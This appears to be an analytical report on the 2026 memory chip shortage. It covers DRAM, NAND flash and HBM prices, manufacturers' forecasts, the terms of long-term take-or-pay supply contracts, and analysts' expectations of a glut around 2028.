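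The effect on phone sales took time to appear. Many people replaced their phones early to avoid higher prices, which gave production a short-term boost, according to TrendForce's *Mobile DRAM Industry Analysis-3Q26* (2026). Most brands also did the bulk of their manufacturing and component buying in the first half of the year. By October, they had used up their cheaper memory and production was shrinking. The annual total will therefore understate how weak the phone market was by the end of the year.

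PCs followed a similar pattern. The big brands stocked up on memory early in the year, so higher costs took months to affect retail prices. In July, TrendForce expected notebook prices to rise across the board as brands began using the more expensive parts, and by October higher memory costs were reducing notebook sales.

Manufacturers also saved money by putting less memory into each machine. Evertiq reported that PC brands reduced the size of the solid-state drives in their mainstream models, and according to TrendForce's *DRAM Industry Analysis-3Q26* (2026), DRAM buyers moved to lower-capacity modules. Some PC brands considered cutting costs by going back to GDDR6, the previous generation of graphics memory, but this offered only limited help because suppliers were phasing it out and its price was rising too. A laptop sold in late 2026 may therefore have been worse than one sold at the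 same price in 2025, a difference that sales figures do not capture.

Processor makers suffered as well. Mark Papermaster, chief technology officer of AMD, Intel's main rival in PC processors, expects the company's revenue from PC chips to decline over the next year (Roach, 2026, *AMD CTO says high RAM prices ‘will free up more memory’*). The article's headline extends the warning to AMD's "entire set of SKUs", or product models. AMD still expects its server revenue to double in 2027, though scarce memory could hold back that market too (EconoTimes, 2026, *AMD Projects 2027 Server Revenue Doubling as Memory Could Limit Growth*).

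Intel depends on the same PC makers, and its finance chief had warned in January that scarce memory could limit revenue. Notebook sales did weaken, as he had feared. In servers, a processor shortage that Tan had admitted to in February held back shipments in the middle of the year. As processor supply improved, cloud providers and server makers ordered more memory to go with the processors, which made the memory shortage worse.

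### How lost PC sales freed memory for servers

Papermaster said the decline in PC sales had an upside because it would free memory for servers. TechPowerUp also reported this point in *AMD CTO Calls Weaker PC Demand Good News for Server Memory Supply*. When a PC brand orders less DRAM, the memory maker can use some of the same wafers for server memory, which usually earns more. But this doesn't increase the total supply, and server memory was scarce enough that servers could absorb all the supply PCs no longer used.

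In the third quarter of 2026, makers shipped 14% more NAND flash than a year earlier, Choi found. If drives for data centers took 30 of every 100 units in 2025, meeting 80% growth in their demand would require 54. Total supply would rise only to 114, leaving 60 units for PCs, phones and everything else, down from 70. Consumer purchases would have to fall by about 14%, and there would still be no surplus.

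The transfer is also slow and incomplete. Factories need time to change products, and server modules need their own components, packaging and tests. Some data center drives need DRAM as well as NAND flash, and in the third quarter a lack of DRAM limited production of the smaller, faster drives. PC brands also released less memory than their falling sales would suggest. In October they were still buying aggressively because they feared suppliers would give PCs even less in 2027.

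Much of the lost demand may only be delayed, since people who keep an old laptop because new ones are too expensive still want a new one. If memory became cheaper, many of them would return, and PC brands would restore the larger configurations they had cut. Weak PC sales are therefore a poor guide to how much memory the world would buy at normal prices, and the returning demand would slow the fall in prices.

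### Two tests of relief

DRAM clearly failed the price test, which requires contract prices to fall from one quarter to the next. Prices rose in the first three quarters, and nothing by early December suggested that the fourth would be different. NAND flash also failed, but less clearly by the end of the year. TrendForce nearly halved its fourth-quarter forecast within two months, and *NAND prices face pressure as end demand freezes in 4Q26* (Han, 2026) reported in early November that suppliers had told DigiTimes prices could no longer rise. Basic NAND flash prices fell in November, but a one-month drop in one product is not enough to pass.

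HBM shows why the shortage can't be judged by price alone, without also looking at deliveries. TrendForce noted that HBM contract prices fell in 2026, while makers had sold all they could produce. Buyers and makers agree on most HBM prices a year ahead, so the lower price reflected negotiations in 2025 and didn't make more HBM available to customers who wanted it.

The delivery test requires that buyers get the volumes they wanted before the shortage. DRAM failed it for almost every group of buyers, including the cloud providers. The result for NAND flash was mixed. Storage chips for phones, which had been very scarce, became easier to get in the third quarter because phone makers wanted fewer of them. By October, those companies were buying only the minimum needed to stay on good terms with suppliers, not the volumes they had wanted before the shortage. Data center drives were still scarce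 in October.

In the fourth quarter, some Chinese cloud providers reduced their orders for 2027, partly because they could not get enough AI processors and already held large stocks. North American companies quickly took the server DRAM those providers gave up, according to 권 (2026), in *삼성·SK, 내년 낸드값 하락 전망…D램 상승 폭도 줄어* ("NAND prices expected to fall next year as DRAM gains narrow"). They also ordered more data center drives, which use NAND flash, but not enough to replace the canceled orders. In early December, DRAM makers could still replace a lost customer within weeks, but NAND flash makers could no longer count on doing so.

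## Who expects the shortage to last through 2028 or longer?

All three memory makers now expect the shortage to continue into 2028, and SK Hynix thinks it could last through 2030. Tan also seems to expect a later end than he did in February. The makers have better evidence than they had then, because their largest customers have signed contracts to buy memory for up to five years, backed by billions of dollars in deposits. These contracts make it likely that AI companies will keep buying a lot of memory, but they are weaker evidence that supply will fall short. Customers in other industries have also gotten out of similar commitments when demand fell.

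### The forecasts from June to October

On 24 June, Micron told investors that supplies of DRAM and NAND flash would stay tight beyond 2027, according to Earnings Whispers' *Micron Technology, Inc. Q3 F2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). Its chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, expected supply to improve gradually in 2028 but could not say when it would catch up with demand. He argued that AI agents need racks of ordinary processors and storage as well as AI processors. Micron had raised its forecast for 2026 server sales growth from low double digits to the high teens in percentage terms. When an analyst asked whether the shortfall in 2027 would be twice as large as in 2026, Mehrotra gave no figure.

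Micron also expects its average cost per bit of DRAM to rise, because newer products are more complex and new factories are expensive. In earlier cycles, the cost per bit usually fell each year, which let makers cut prices without losing money. But rising costs are a poor reason to expect high prices to last. Micron's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, was 84.9% in that quarter, so prices could fall a long way before reaching production costs.

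The longest forecast came in July from Simon Chen, chairman of Adata, a Taiwanese company that sells memory modules. *Adata chairman says DRAM shortage will last another 10 years* (James, 2026) reports that he expected the shortage to last another decade and dismissed talk of an AI bubble until "2040 or 2050". If makers can meet 90% of demand in 2026 and demand then grows by 19% a year, the shortage would last until 2036 only if supply grew by no more than about 20% a year throughout. That is possible, but memory makers would have to pass up very high profits for a decade, or demand would have to keep exceeding supply even after several rounds of new factories.

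Samsung's forecast followed on 30 July, when Kim Jaejune, the memory executive who had predicted limited expansion in January, told analysts that the shortage would be worse in 2027 than in 2026 and would continue in 2028. Chen (2026), in *Samsung*, describes it as persisting "through 2028", while the headline in The News International uses "until 2028". Kim's quoted words support only the claim that some shortage will remain in 2028.

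Micron became more pessimistic at the end of September, when Mehrotra said he expected conditions to be "much tighter" in 2027 and 2028 than in 2026. Swain reported that most of Micron's talks with customers were by then about supply for 2028. In response, Neil Shah of Counterpoint, the research firm that in March had named 2028 as the likely turning point, said heads of corporate IT should choose carefully which equipment to upgrade and which to keep longer.

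On 28 October, SK Hynix warned that the shortage could persist through 2030, though the headline of Ganglani's article uses "will" instead of "could". Wang reports that SK Hynix and Samsung both blamed surging AI demand and manufacturing processes that delay new capacity.

| Date (2026) | Forecaster | How long the shortage lasts | Main business |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 June | Micron | Beyond 2027 | Memory |
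| July | Chen (Adata), in James | Ten more years, for DRAM | Memory modules |
| 30 July | Samsung | Worse in 2027, continuing in 2028 | Memory, phones and other electronics |
| September | Tan, in Fan | No end date; 2027 could be worse than 2026 | Processors |
| End of September | Micron, in Swain | 2027 and 2028 much tighter than 2026 | Memory |
| October | Tan, in TechRadar | Two to three more years, for AI hardware | Processors |
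| 28 October | SK Hynix, in Ganglani | Possibly through 2030 | Memory |

Between December 2025 and September 2026, Micron extended its forecast of tight supply by about two years, mostly because demand kept exceeding expectations. In December it expected supply to stay tight beyond 2026, in June beyond 2027, and by the end of September it expected 2028 to be tighter than 2026. The change supports Tan's February warning, which gave a later date than most did at the time. It also shows how little memory makers knew about demand two years ahead, and the forecast could shorten just as quickly.

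### Did Tan's date move?

Tan gave no new end date in September. Fan reports that Tan thought the shortage could be worse in 2027 than in 2026 and that its cost was already affecting phones and notebook PCs. This is consistent with his February forecast of no relief before 2028.

In October 2026, Tan told Asia Future Forward, a DBS Bank conference in Singapore, that AI hardware would be in short supply for another two to three years, according to TechRadar. That would put the end of the shortage between October 2028 and October 2029. His February forecast could have meant any time in 2028, so the two forecasts overlap only in the last three months of that year.

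He therefore probably moved his date later, by anything from a few months to more than a year. The evidence is thin because TechRadar took the remark from Wccftech, and "AI hardware" could include processors and other parts that were also scarce. TechRadar interprets the phrase as memory, which is plausible because he was discussing how much memory AI uses.

### How the long-term agreements work

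Memory makers used to sell most of their output on short contracts. At an investor forum in August, Mehrotra described the industry's old "long-term" agreements as handshake deals that ran for only 12 months and did not oblige customers to buy anything, according to 박 (2026), in *마이크론 회장이 밝힌 '메모리 장기공급계약'의 비밀* ("The secret of long-term memory contracts, as revealed by Micron's chairman"). In a comparison of contracts summarized in Wallstreetcn's *详解存储长协* ("Long-term memory agreements explained"), Goldman Sachs estimated that even these agreements covered only 20–30% of output between 2023 and 2025.

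As the shortage grew, Samsung and SK Hynix first moved from long fixed-price contracts to shorter ones, some of which let them adjust the price after delivery, Tom's Hardware reported. By January 2026, the smaller Taiwanese makers Nanya and Winbond were mostly signing agreements that fixed the volume for at least two years but left the price open, according to TrendForce's *Volume-Locked, Price-Flexible LTAs Gain Ground in DRAM* (2026). The five-year contracts followed. Samsung, which had accepted deals as short as a quarter in 2025, reportedly began to require at least three years for every new agreement, according to TrendForce.

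Micron has disclosed the most about its terms. It had signed 16 agreements by June, most running until the end of 2030. They are take-or-pay contracts, so customers owe money for the agreed volume even if they don't collect it. In the largest contracts, the price follows the market each quarter but stays between a floor and a ceiling, according to Futurum Group's *Micron Q3 FY 2026*. The ceiling for existing products is the market price in the second quarter of 2026. Micron hasn't disclosed the floor, but says it would earn a higher gross margin at that price than at the peak of any past cycle, when the margin reached the low 60s.

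On the June call, Krish Sankar of the investment bank TD Cowen estimated that a margin equal to the old peak would put the floor at about $700 for a 64-gigabyte server module, which then sold for about $1,500. Mehrotra replied that the margin at the floor would be well above that peak. If the floor were $700, a cautious figure, a customer would pay $1,500 if the market price rose to $2,000, $1,000 if it fell to $1,000, and $700 if it fell to $400.

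That floor is about 2.7 times the $255 such a module cost in the third quarter of 2025. If the estimate is roughly right, Micron's largest contract customers cannot return to the old price before 2031 unless Micron releases them. They can get relief only through smaller price falls and reliable deliveries.

Customers also have to provide security under the 16 agreements. Micron expected about $18 billion in cash deposits and $4 billion in letters of credit, which are banks' promises to pay if the customer does not. The deposits are separate from the price of the memory, and Micron will return them over time, mostly in the second half of the contracts. Until then, it can spend the money as it likes. Customers who abandon their agreements lose their deposits, according to *How one chip stock reversed the global tech selloff* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

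The South Korean makers' contracts are similar but less uniform. Samsung signs for five years and adds another year annually, so the contract always has about five years left. It includes upfront payments and a price floor for standard products, and Samsung had received about a quarter of the payments by early August. SK Hynix varies the price, deposit and structure by customer and product. These details come from *삼성·SK·마이크론의 '메모리 5년 계약' 시대의 다른 셈 법* ("Different calculations in the era of five-year memory contracts"; 박, 2026), which adds that makers and customers generally renegotiate prices every six or twelve months. Some of the new contracts in the Goldman Sachs comparison have a price floor but no ceiling, so the customer bears the whole risk of higher prices.

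| Maker | Share of output under contract | Usual length | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | 60–70% of capacity once talks are complete | Five years, extended annually | Floor for standard products |
| SK Hynix | More than 50% of capacity in 2027 and 2028 | Five years | Varies by customer |
| Micron (June) | About 20% of DRAM and a third of NAND flash through 2030 | Five years, three for carmakers | Usually a floor and a ceiling |
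| Sandisk (NAND flash only) | More than half of fiscal 2027 shipments and two-thirds of fiscal 2028 | Over four years on average | Floor |

*Samsung signs five-year memory deals as chip shortage stretches to 2028* (Wang, 2026) reports that by the end of July Samsung had signed with five large data center customers and was in final talks with five more. The Goldman Sachs comparison treats the 60–70% for Samsung as the share the company expected after signing all ten, although some news reports give it as the share already sold. *Memory LTAs lock up 50-70% of capacity* (Han, 2026) cites supply chain sources who in September put Samsung and SK Hynix at about 70%, Micron at 60% and Kioxia at 50%. The figure for SK Hynix is well above the "more than 50%" the company itself disclosed a month later.

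Mehrotra said at the end of September that customers had committed to more than 75% of Micron's 2027 output. Much of that is under the five-year agreements, but the figure may include ordinary contracts that cover only 2027.

### What the contracts show about demand

A take-or-pay contract is much better evidence of demand than an ordinary order. A PC company that orders 167 units to be sure of getting 100 can normally cancel the rest, but under take-or-pay it would owe money for the 67 it didn't need. The contracts therefore remove one of the main reasons to doubt the makers' February forecasts, which were based on order books that panic buying had inflated.

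Commitments were also still growing in the summer of 2026. Sandisk, an American maker of NAND flash, had contracts for a third of its fiscal 2028 shipments in the spring and about two-thirds by August. *Memory giants lock in up to 70% of capacity under long-term deals* (Han, 2026) reports that by October, AI companies as well as cloud providers were signing contracts for three to five years. These customers know their data center plans better than outside forecasters do.

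But contracts only set a minimum for demand, while a shortage depends on how much customers want in total. Suppose customers expect to need between 60 and 140 units of memory in 2029, depending on how AI develops. If they commit only to the 60 they can safely promise to buy, makers with a capacity of 100 will have sold 60% of it in advance. Makers will be badly short if demand is 140 and have a large surplus if it is 70. Even if contracts cover 70% of output, the other 30% has no guaranteed buyer, which is more than enough to cause a glut.

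The guaranteed amounts are also smaller than the headlines suggest. Fourteen of Micron's 16 agreements come to about $100 billion at the minimum volume and price, which S&P Global describes as the minimum that Micron can enforce. Over the four and a half years to the end of 2030, that is about $22 billion a year, or 11% of the roughly $200 billion annual rate at which Micron was bringing in revenue. Mehrotra expects the agreements to bring in about a quarter of revenue, but that depends on prices staying well above the minimum. Sandisk's eight contracts guarantee a larger share of its revenue. They are worth at least $93.9 billion, or about half of its current annual revenue for each year they last.

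The price terms suggest that neither side was certain the shortage would last until 2030. A memory maker that was sure of this would have little need for a price floor and would not want to cap its prices at mid-2026 levels. Lichtenberg reports that Micron accepted a cap partly because its biggest customers pushed back against higher prices. In return, Micron got protection against a fall in prices. The customers may have signed because they feared higher prices or losing supplies to a competitor, even if they thought a glut was quite possible.

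### Have customers escaped such contracts before?

Chip buyers have changed long-term contracts before, usually with the supplier's consent. Many signed such contracts during the pandemic chip shortage, and suppliers renegotiated or postponed them when the shortage turned into a surplus. Microchip Technology, which makes small control chips, started a program in 2021 that required long-term commitments from customers, then ended it a few years later. Its chief executive, Steve Sanghi, said in November 2025 that the company would not force customers to buy anything they didn't need. These examples come from a Wall Street Journal analysis, which Wallstreetcn's *存储的风险* ("The risk in memory") summarizes.

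Suppliers had practical reasons to give way. If a supplier forces a customer to take chips it can't use, the customer will store them and buy fewer later, so the supplier gains little revenue over the whole period. The supplier also risks losing the customer to a more flexible competitor.

More recently, two of LG Energy Solution's car battery contracts, worth 9.6 trillion won with Ford and 3.9 trillion won with FBPS, ended early when demand for electric cars slowed. In 박 (2026), *배터리의 LTA와 무엇이 다른가* ("How do they differ from battery contracts?"), Roh Geun-chang of Hyundai Motor Securities argues that memory is different, because consumers determine electric car sales, while large technology companies decide how many data centers to build. But those companies also need customers. Oracle had $638 billion in contracts it had yet to fulfill, and one of the largest was with OpenAI. If OpenAI needed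 less computing power or could not pay for it, Oracle would need less memory, and other cloud providers would probably be cutting back at the same time.

Memory makers have misjudged their cycle before. In 2022 they said better management and new markets had made their earnings more predictable. Less than a year later, customers were cutting orders and unsold chips were filling warehouses, Fortune (2023) reported. The old agreements were not binding, however, so that downturn did not test contracts like today's.

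The new agreements are harder to escape. Mehrotra says that Micron's contain no exit clause, and Micron can keep the deposits without going to court. The deposits and letters of credit together amount to roughly 22% of the guaranteed revenue, which would be $154 on a module with a floor price of $700. If the market price fell to $400, a customer that walked away would save $300 on each module and lose $154, leaving it $146 better off. The loss would deter the customer only while the market price stayed above about $546. Below that, Micron would have to rely on a lawsuit or on the customer's wish for a good relationship.

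A market price of $546 would still be more than twice the price before the shortage, so the contracts would probably hold through an ordinary fall in prices. A return to 2025 levels would severely strain them, and the parties would probably compromise, for example by lowering the floor or spreading the same volume over more years. PC and phone makers would benefit because they could buy the memory that cloud providers declined to take.

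TechInsights' *The Chip Insider* doubted that long-term supply agreements would return, and expected any return to be temporary because customers always want lower prices. The agreements did return, but they may still plausibly be temporary. Memory makers dropped long fixed-price contracts when the market turned in their favor, and customers will probably demand shorter ones when it turns back.

### Forecasters who sell memory

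Nearly everyone in the table of forecasts profits when buyers believe in a long shortage. The memory makers' stake in that belief has, if anything, grown since February, because they now sell contracts that run until 2030. Adata does not make chips, but it sells memory and gains when its inventory rises in value. Tan is an exception, since expensive memory hurts Intel's PC business, but in February he was repeating what memory makers had told him. Gartner also has no memory to sell, and it forecast a DRAM shortage through 2030 before any of the makers did so publicly.

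The makers defend themselves by saying that they are investing their own money. Micron's growing factory budget is good evidence that it is sincere, because the spending would be reckless if it privately expected demand to collapse. But part of the money comes from customers. Micron expected to receive more than $10 billion of the $18 billion in deposits by the end of fiscal 2026, and it may use them for factories. The price floors would also reduce its losses if the market fell.

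Investment is even weaker evidence of how long the shortage will last. A factory that opens in 2028 can make money without a shortage, as long as customers buy its output at a reasonable price. If memory makers build more because they expect scarcity, the scarcity should end sooner. They also invested heavily before earlier gluts, when their expectations were presumably just as sincere.

Share prices can't show when the shortage will end, but they do show that many investors thought demand was less secure than the makers' contracts made it look. Samsung's shares rose by as much as 8% on the day of its July forecast but closed 1.1% lower. SK Hynix's shares rose 10.9% on the day it warned of a shortage through 2030, but remained just over 50% below their mid-year peak. Ganglani attributes the fall to fears that AI spending will slow because of delays in building data centers and doubts about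 returns.

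## Who expects it to end sooner or turn into a glut?

Market researchers and investment banks mostly expect the shortage to end earlier than the memory makers do. In late November 2026, TrendForce forecast that conventional DRAM prices would level off in the second half of 2027 and fall from early 2028, and that NAND flash prices would start falling about a year earlier. Goldman Sachs also expects cheaper DRAM in 2028. These DRAM forecasts fit Tan's warning of no relief until 2028. But Micron expects the market to be tighter in 2028 than in 2026, and SK Hynix has talked of a shortage through 2030.

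### How earlier shortages became gluts

Memory makers tend to respond to high prices by expanding at the same time, because a maker that holds back while its rivals build loses market share. Factories take two to three years to build, so prices stay high while the makers are deciding, and then the new output arrives all at once.

Buyers make the swing larger by stocking up while prices rise and drawing on that stock once prices start to fall. A PC company that uses 100 units of memory a quarter and decides to cut its stock by 40 will buy only 60 that quarter, even if it sells as many PCs as before.

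The last two big cycles show how far prices can drop. The table uses the contract price of an 8-gigabit DDR4 chip, which was standard PC memory in those years.

| Cycle | Length of the rise | Peak | Length of the fall | Low | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–2019 | Just over two years | $8.19 (September 2018) | About a year | $2.81 (late 2019) | 66% |
| 2021–2023 | About seven months | $4.10 (summer 2021) | Almost two years | $1.30 (summer 2023) | 68% |

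In the first cycle, new capacity arrived just as cloud providers paused their orders to use up stock. SK Hynix's operating profit fell from 20.8 trillion won in 2018 to 2.7 trillion in 2019. In the second cycle, people who had bought PCs during the pandemic did not need new ones in 2022. SK Hynix lost 7.7 trillion won in 2023.

Prices also dipped shortly before the present shortage. I-Connect007's *Passive Buyer Strategies Drive DRAM Contract Prices Down Across the Board* reports a TrendForce forecast that conventional DRAM prices would fall 8–13% in the first quarter of 2025, as PC makers ran down their stocks and Chinese suppliers made more DDR4. A year later, prices nearly doubled in one quarter.

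In this cycle, long-term agreements cover much of the makers' output, and TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* (2026) suggests that they could moderate the usual swings. It also forecasts that Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron will generate about $1.3 trillion in free cash flow (the money left after running costs and investment) from DRAM between 2026 and 2028. With that much cash, the makers could easily survive a downturn, but they could also afford to build far too many factories.

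Memory makers started out cautiously. TrendForce's *Memory Industry to Maintain Cautious CapEx in 2026* (2025) forecast that DRAM investment would rise only 14% in 2026, to $61.3 billion, with the emphasis mostly on better processes rather than extra capacity. But by July 2026, TrendForce reported that all three makers were expanding and had new factories coming online. *强劲的2027、审慎的2028* ("A strong 2027, a more cautious 2028"; 张, 2026) reports that SK Hynix has since moved the completion of its whole Yongin site from 2045 to 2033, and that Samsung has started an HBM plant at Onyang about a year early, with production due in June 2028.

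Wang (2026) reported in July, in *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand*, that a rally in memory shares had stalled because investors feared record spending on data centers would end in an oversupply of DRAM. In September, Howell (2026) listed future overcapacity among the risks for the United States in *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Past cycles are good evidence that a glut will follow at some point, but much weaker evidence about the year, because one of the two rises in the table lasted nearly four times as long as the other.

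### TrendForce's forecasts for DRAM

TrendForce published three outlooks within ten days in November. In the first, given at an event in Seoul on 18 November, it expected conventional DRAM prices to rise 5–10% in the first quarter of 2027, 3–8% in the second and 0–5% in each of the last two, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026).

Compounded, these increases would make DRAM 8% to 31% more expensive at the end of 2027 than a year earlier, after roughly quadrupling in price in 2026. The low figure uses the bottom of every range (1.05 × 1.03 = 1.08), and the high figure uses the top (1.10 × 1.08 × 1.05 × 1.05 = 1.31).

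On 25 November, TrendForce said prices might not rise in the second half. If its ranges for the first half still hold, the increase over the year would be 8% to 19%. The bottom of the range is the same as in the earlier outlook because that outlook had already allowed for two flat quarters.

The outlook of 27 November extended the forecast to 2028 and added a pessimistic case. In the base case, the first broad fall in DRAM contract prices comes in the first quarter of 2028, according to GeekRadar's *Why SSD flash could get cheaper a year before RAM does* (2026). In the pessimistic case, it comes in the fourth quarter of 2027, because server purchases slow more sharply and companies throughout the supply chain start running down their stocks. Even then, DRAM would end that year 3–13% more expensive than it began if its price rose 8–19% in the first half, stayed level in the third quarter and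 fell 5% in the fourth.

TrendForce gives several reasons for the weaker outlook, which 第一财经's *机构：需求能见度低、供应链转趋保守，2028年DRAM合约价走跌风险升温* (2026) ("Risk of falling DRAM contract prices in 2028 rises") lists:

- Changes in US policy could slow the construction of data centers.
- Nvidia may change how it finances neoclouds, the smaller cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI processors.
- International tensions could affect where the most advanced chips go and who can rent computing power.

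Each of these would reduce memory orders indirectly, because a company that cannot finish a data center or pay for its processors doesn't need the memory that goes with them. TrendForce found that suppliers and buyers were already reviewing their plans for 2027 and 2028, but that DRAM purchasing had slowed only slightly. It published two cases because, it said, the size of the effect was still unclear.

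The first real test came when Chinese cloud providers cut orders, though North American buyers largely made up for the cuts in DRAM. GeekRadar adds that the cuts were to purchases outside long-term agreements, so the contracts held. Such replacement is reassuring for memory makers as long as only some customers are cutting back, but it would not work if the North American companies cut their orders.

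Counterpoint's forecast is slightly less bullish than TrendForce's first outlook. Counterpoint expects smaller price increases through the first quarter of 2027 and stable prices from around mid-2027, EconoTimes reports.

TrendForce has called the end of a price rise too early before. In July 2025, it thought contract prices were increasingly likely to fall in the first half of 2026, and in September it still expected them to decline from early 2026, about four months later. Instead, they rose by 93–98% in the first quarter. TrendForce is now forecasting further ahead, predicting a fall that is more than a year away.

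### Why a lowered forecast can still mean record revenue

TrendForce also lowered its revenue forecasts on 25 November. It now expects the DRAM market to grow 69% in 2027, to $1.15 trillion, and the NAND flash market to grow 29%, to $419.3 billion, according to 金融界's *TrendForce预测2027年DRAM产值1.15万亿美元 合约价涨幅逐季放缓* (2026) ("TrendForce forecasts DRAM revenue of $1.15 trillion in 2027 as contract price gains slow").

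The cut lowered a recent and very high forecast. In May, TrendForce's *Agentic AI Drives Structural Expansion in Memory Demand* (2026) forecast a 2027 memory market of $1.28 trillion, of which EMSNow gives $903.3 billion for DRAM. Even after the cut, the November figures total $1.57 trillion, 23% more than the May forecast.

A 69% rise in revenue is consistent with small quarterly price increases because most of it comes from comparing whole years. On an index where conventional DRAM cost 100 at the end of 2025, the average for 2026 is about 320 and the fourth quarter is about 408. If prices rise by the middle of TrendForce's ranges in the first half of 2027 and then stay at about 463, the average for 2027 would be 457. That is 43% more than in 2026, although prices would have risen only 13% during the year.

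HBM accounts for much of the rest. Goldman Sachs expects the HBM market to grow from $60 billion in 2026 to $200 billion in 2027, 张 reports. Most of that growth comes from higher prices. Goldman forecast in August that average HBM prices would rise 87% at Samsung and 100% at SK Hynix, according to 金融界's *高盛：市场对存储器行业担忧过度* (2026) ("Goldman Sachs: market is too worried about the memory industry"). AI companies will therefore pay much more for their scarcest kind of memory in 2027, even if PC memory prices level off.

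### NAND flash could turn first

NAND flash is much closer to a surplus than DRAM. TrendForce expects NAND contract prices to stay flat or fall by up to 5% in the first quarter of 2027, then decline across the board from the second quarter. IT之家's *TrendForce下调2027年存储器产值预估，DRAM合约价下半年有望持平* (2026) ("TrendForce lowers its 2027 memory revenue estimate") attributes this to fast-growing output and to cloud providers' order cuts, which other buyers offset only in DRAM.

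In July, TrendForce's *NAND Flash Supply Growth to Outpace Demand in 2027* (2026) forecast that the shortage would ease in the second half of 2027. Four months later, TrendForce expected prices to reverse as much as half a year earlier than that.

The NAND market could move from shortage to surplus within a year. Circuits Assembly's *NAND Flash Shortages to Ease in Second Half of 2027* reports TrendForce's estimate of a 4–5% deficit in 2026, and GeekRadar reports TrendForce's latest forecast of 25–30% supply growth in 2027. If demand grew by 19%, the average rate in the long-range projection used earlier, a 4.5% deficit would become a surplus of about 2%. At the slower supply growth that SK Hynix expected, the deficit would not close, so the disagreement is about how much the makers will produce.

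Demand for memory in phones and PCs is weak. Circuits Assembly reports that TrendForce expected smartphone production to fall 15–20% in 2026 and to keep falling, more slowly, in 2027. New PCs also have smaller drives, which reduces demand further.

The main risk to this forecast is wider use of AI agents. In July, TrendForce's memory price service, DRAMeXchange, wrote in *Diverging Memory Market Outlook in 2027 as DRAM Supply Remains Tight* (2026) that a breakthrough in their use could absorb much of the extra supply, because agents need fast drives.

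### The banks' view of 2028

Goldman Sachs changed its view of 2028 within a few months. In August, it called investors' worries about memory overdone and noted that Samsung and SK Hynix held only two to four weeks of inventory, compared with a normal four to five, 金融界 reported. In late November, it cut its target price for SK Hynix shares from 3.5 million won to 2 million and for Samsung shares from 500,000 won to 350,000.

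Goldman's view of 2027 hardly changed. It thinks 2027 could be the tightest year for DRAM supply in fifteen years, with supply 5.1% short of demand. It expects the shortfall to shrink to 1.2% in 2028, according to 김 (2026), in *반도체 호시절도 내년까지"…삼전닉스 목표가 잇따라 낮춘 IB들* ("The good times for chips last only until next year").

| Goldman's price forecast (yearly average) | 2027 | 2028 | Previous forecast for 2028 |
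|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional DRAM | +32% | −19% | −5% |
| NAND flash | +20% | −21% | −14% |

The price increases Goldman forecasts for 2027 are smaller than they look, again because they compare yearly averages. On the same index, a 32% increase takes the average for conventional DRAM to about 422 in 2027, 4% above the level expected at the end of 2026. The 19% fall then brings it to about 342. For NAND flash, a 20% increase would put the 2027 average about 6% below the level expected at the end of 2026, so prices would have to fall during the year. These figures are approximate because they combine Goldman's forecasts with TrendForce's price estimates.

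Goldman attributes its more cautious view of 2028 to extra supply, mainly from China, and weaker demand from phones and PCs. It forecasts that CXMT's output will grow 48% in 2026, 36% in 2027 and 32% in 2028. CXMT alone can't explain most of the easing between 2027 and 2028, so most of it probably has to come from weak phone and PC sales and other makers' new factories. If CXMT made a tenth of the world's DRAM in 2027, growing by 32% instead of 25% would add only 0.7 percentage points to world supply.

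A shortfall of 1.2% is also well within the margin of error. If demand were slightly more than 1% lower than Goldman expects, the shortage would disappear, and if it were about 4% higher, 2028 would be about as tight as 2027.

Other banks have reached similar conclusions. On 9 November, Shawn Kim of Morgan Stanley cut his target for SK Hynix by 38% and warned that new factories starting up from late 2027 could hurt profits from 2028, 김 reports. GF Securities, a Chinese brokerage, expects a much steeper fall, with DRAM dropping from a peak of $16 per gigabyte in 2027 to $8 in 2028 in its base case and by 75% in its extreme case, according to TechRadar's *Ready for a return to 'pre-AI pricing' with RAM?*. GF had just lowered its 2027 DRAM price forecast because of order cuts in China, EconoTimes' *GF Securities Lowers 2027 DRAM Price Forecast Amid Some China Order Cuts* (2026) reported.

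If the index for conventional DRAM prices peaks near TrendForce's figure of 463, the 75% drop in GF's extreme case would leave it at about 116. That is 70% above its summer 2025 level of about 68. A two-thirds drop, as in the last two gluts, would leave prices at more than twice the summer 2025 level. On all of these forecasts, prices would therefore fail the recovery test in 2028, which requires them to return to near their pre-shortage level.

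### Can cloud providers keep paying?

TrendForce's figures suggest that memory prices cannot keep rising as they did in 2026. In August, it estimated that DRAM and NAND flash would account for 47% of the major cloud providers' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. It expected their total capital spending to rise 98% in 2026 and another 50% in 2027 (DRAMeXchange, *Memory Prices Soar*, 2026).

If the providers spent 100 in 2025, these growth rates give 198 in 2026 and 297 in 2027.

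| | 2026 | 2027 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total capital spending | 198 | 297 | +50% |
| Memory | 93 | 202 | +117% |
| Everything else | 105 | 95 | −9% |

Memory would take more than the whole increase in the providers' budgets, leaving them 9% less to spend on processors, buildings, power and networks. They would probably not accept that, because memory is useful only together with the rest. If they kept their budgets at the 2026 level, the memory in TrendForce's forecast would cost slightly more than their entire budgets.

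TrendForce said providers could either raise their budgets further to get the processors they want or put less memory in each system, for example by using smaller server modules or less HBM per chip. Nvidia has already taken the second approach by cutting the memory in its Vera Rubin modules. TrendForce also mentioned chips with an AI model's architecture built into the hardware.

The 68% is probably too high by now, because TrendForce has lowered its revenue forecasts for 2027. However, Morgan Stanley made a similar estimate. According to a headline from 第一财经, it expected memory to take more than half of global cloud capital spending in 2027, which it forecast at $1.2 trillion.

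TrendForce noted in July that a few providers were already spending more than their businesses brought in. They can cover the difference with savings or loans, but only while lenders and shareholders expect AI to be profitable.

A limit on budgets would not by itself cause a collapse. A provider with a fixed amount to spend on memory buys 25% more of it when the price falls by 20%, and this extra demand slows the fall. Limited budgets are therefore a good reason to expect prices to level off, as TrendForce does for the second half of 2027. A glut would require providers to cut their budgets or memory makers to produce far more.

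### What a cut in AI spending would do

The market is very exposed to such a cut. TrendForce estimated that HBM and server memory modules would take 51% of all DRAM supply in 2026, measured in bits. If buyers of these products reduced their purchases by 10%, they would free about 5% of the world's DRAM, which is roughly the shortage Goldman expects in 2027. Many PC and phone makers have been buying less than they want, so they would take some of it, but probably at lower prices.

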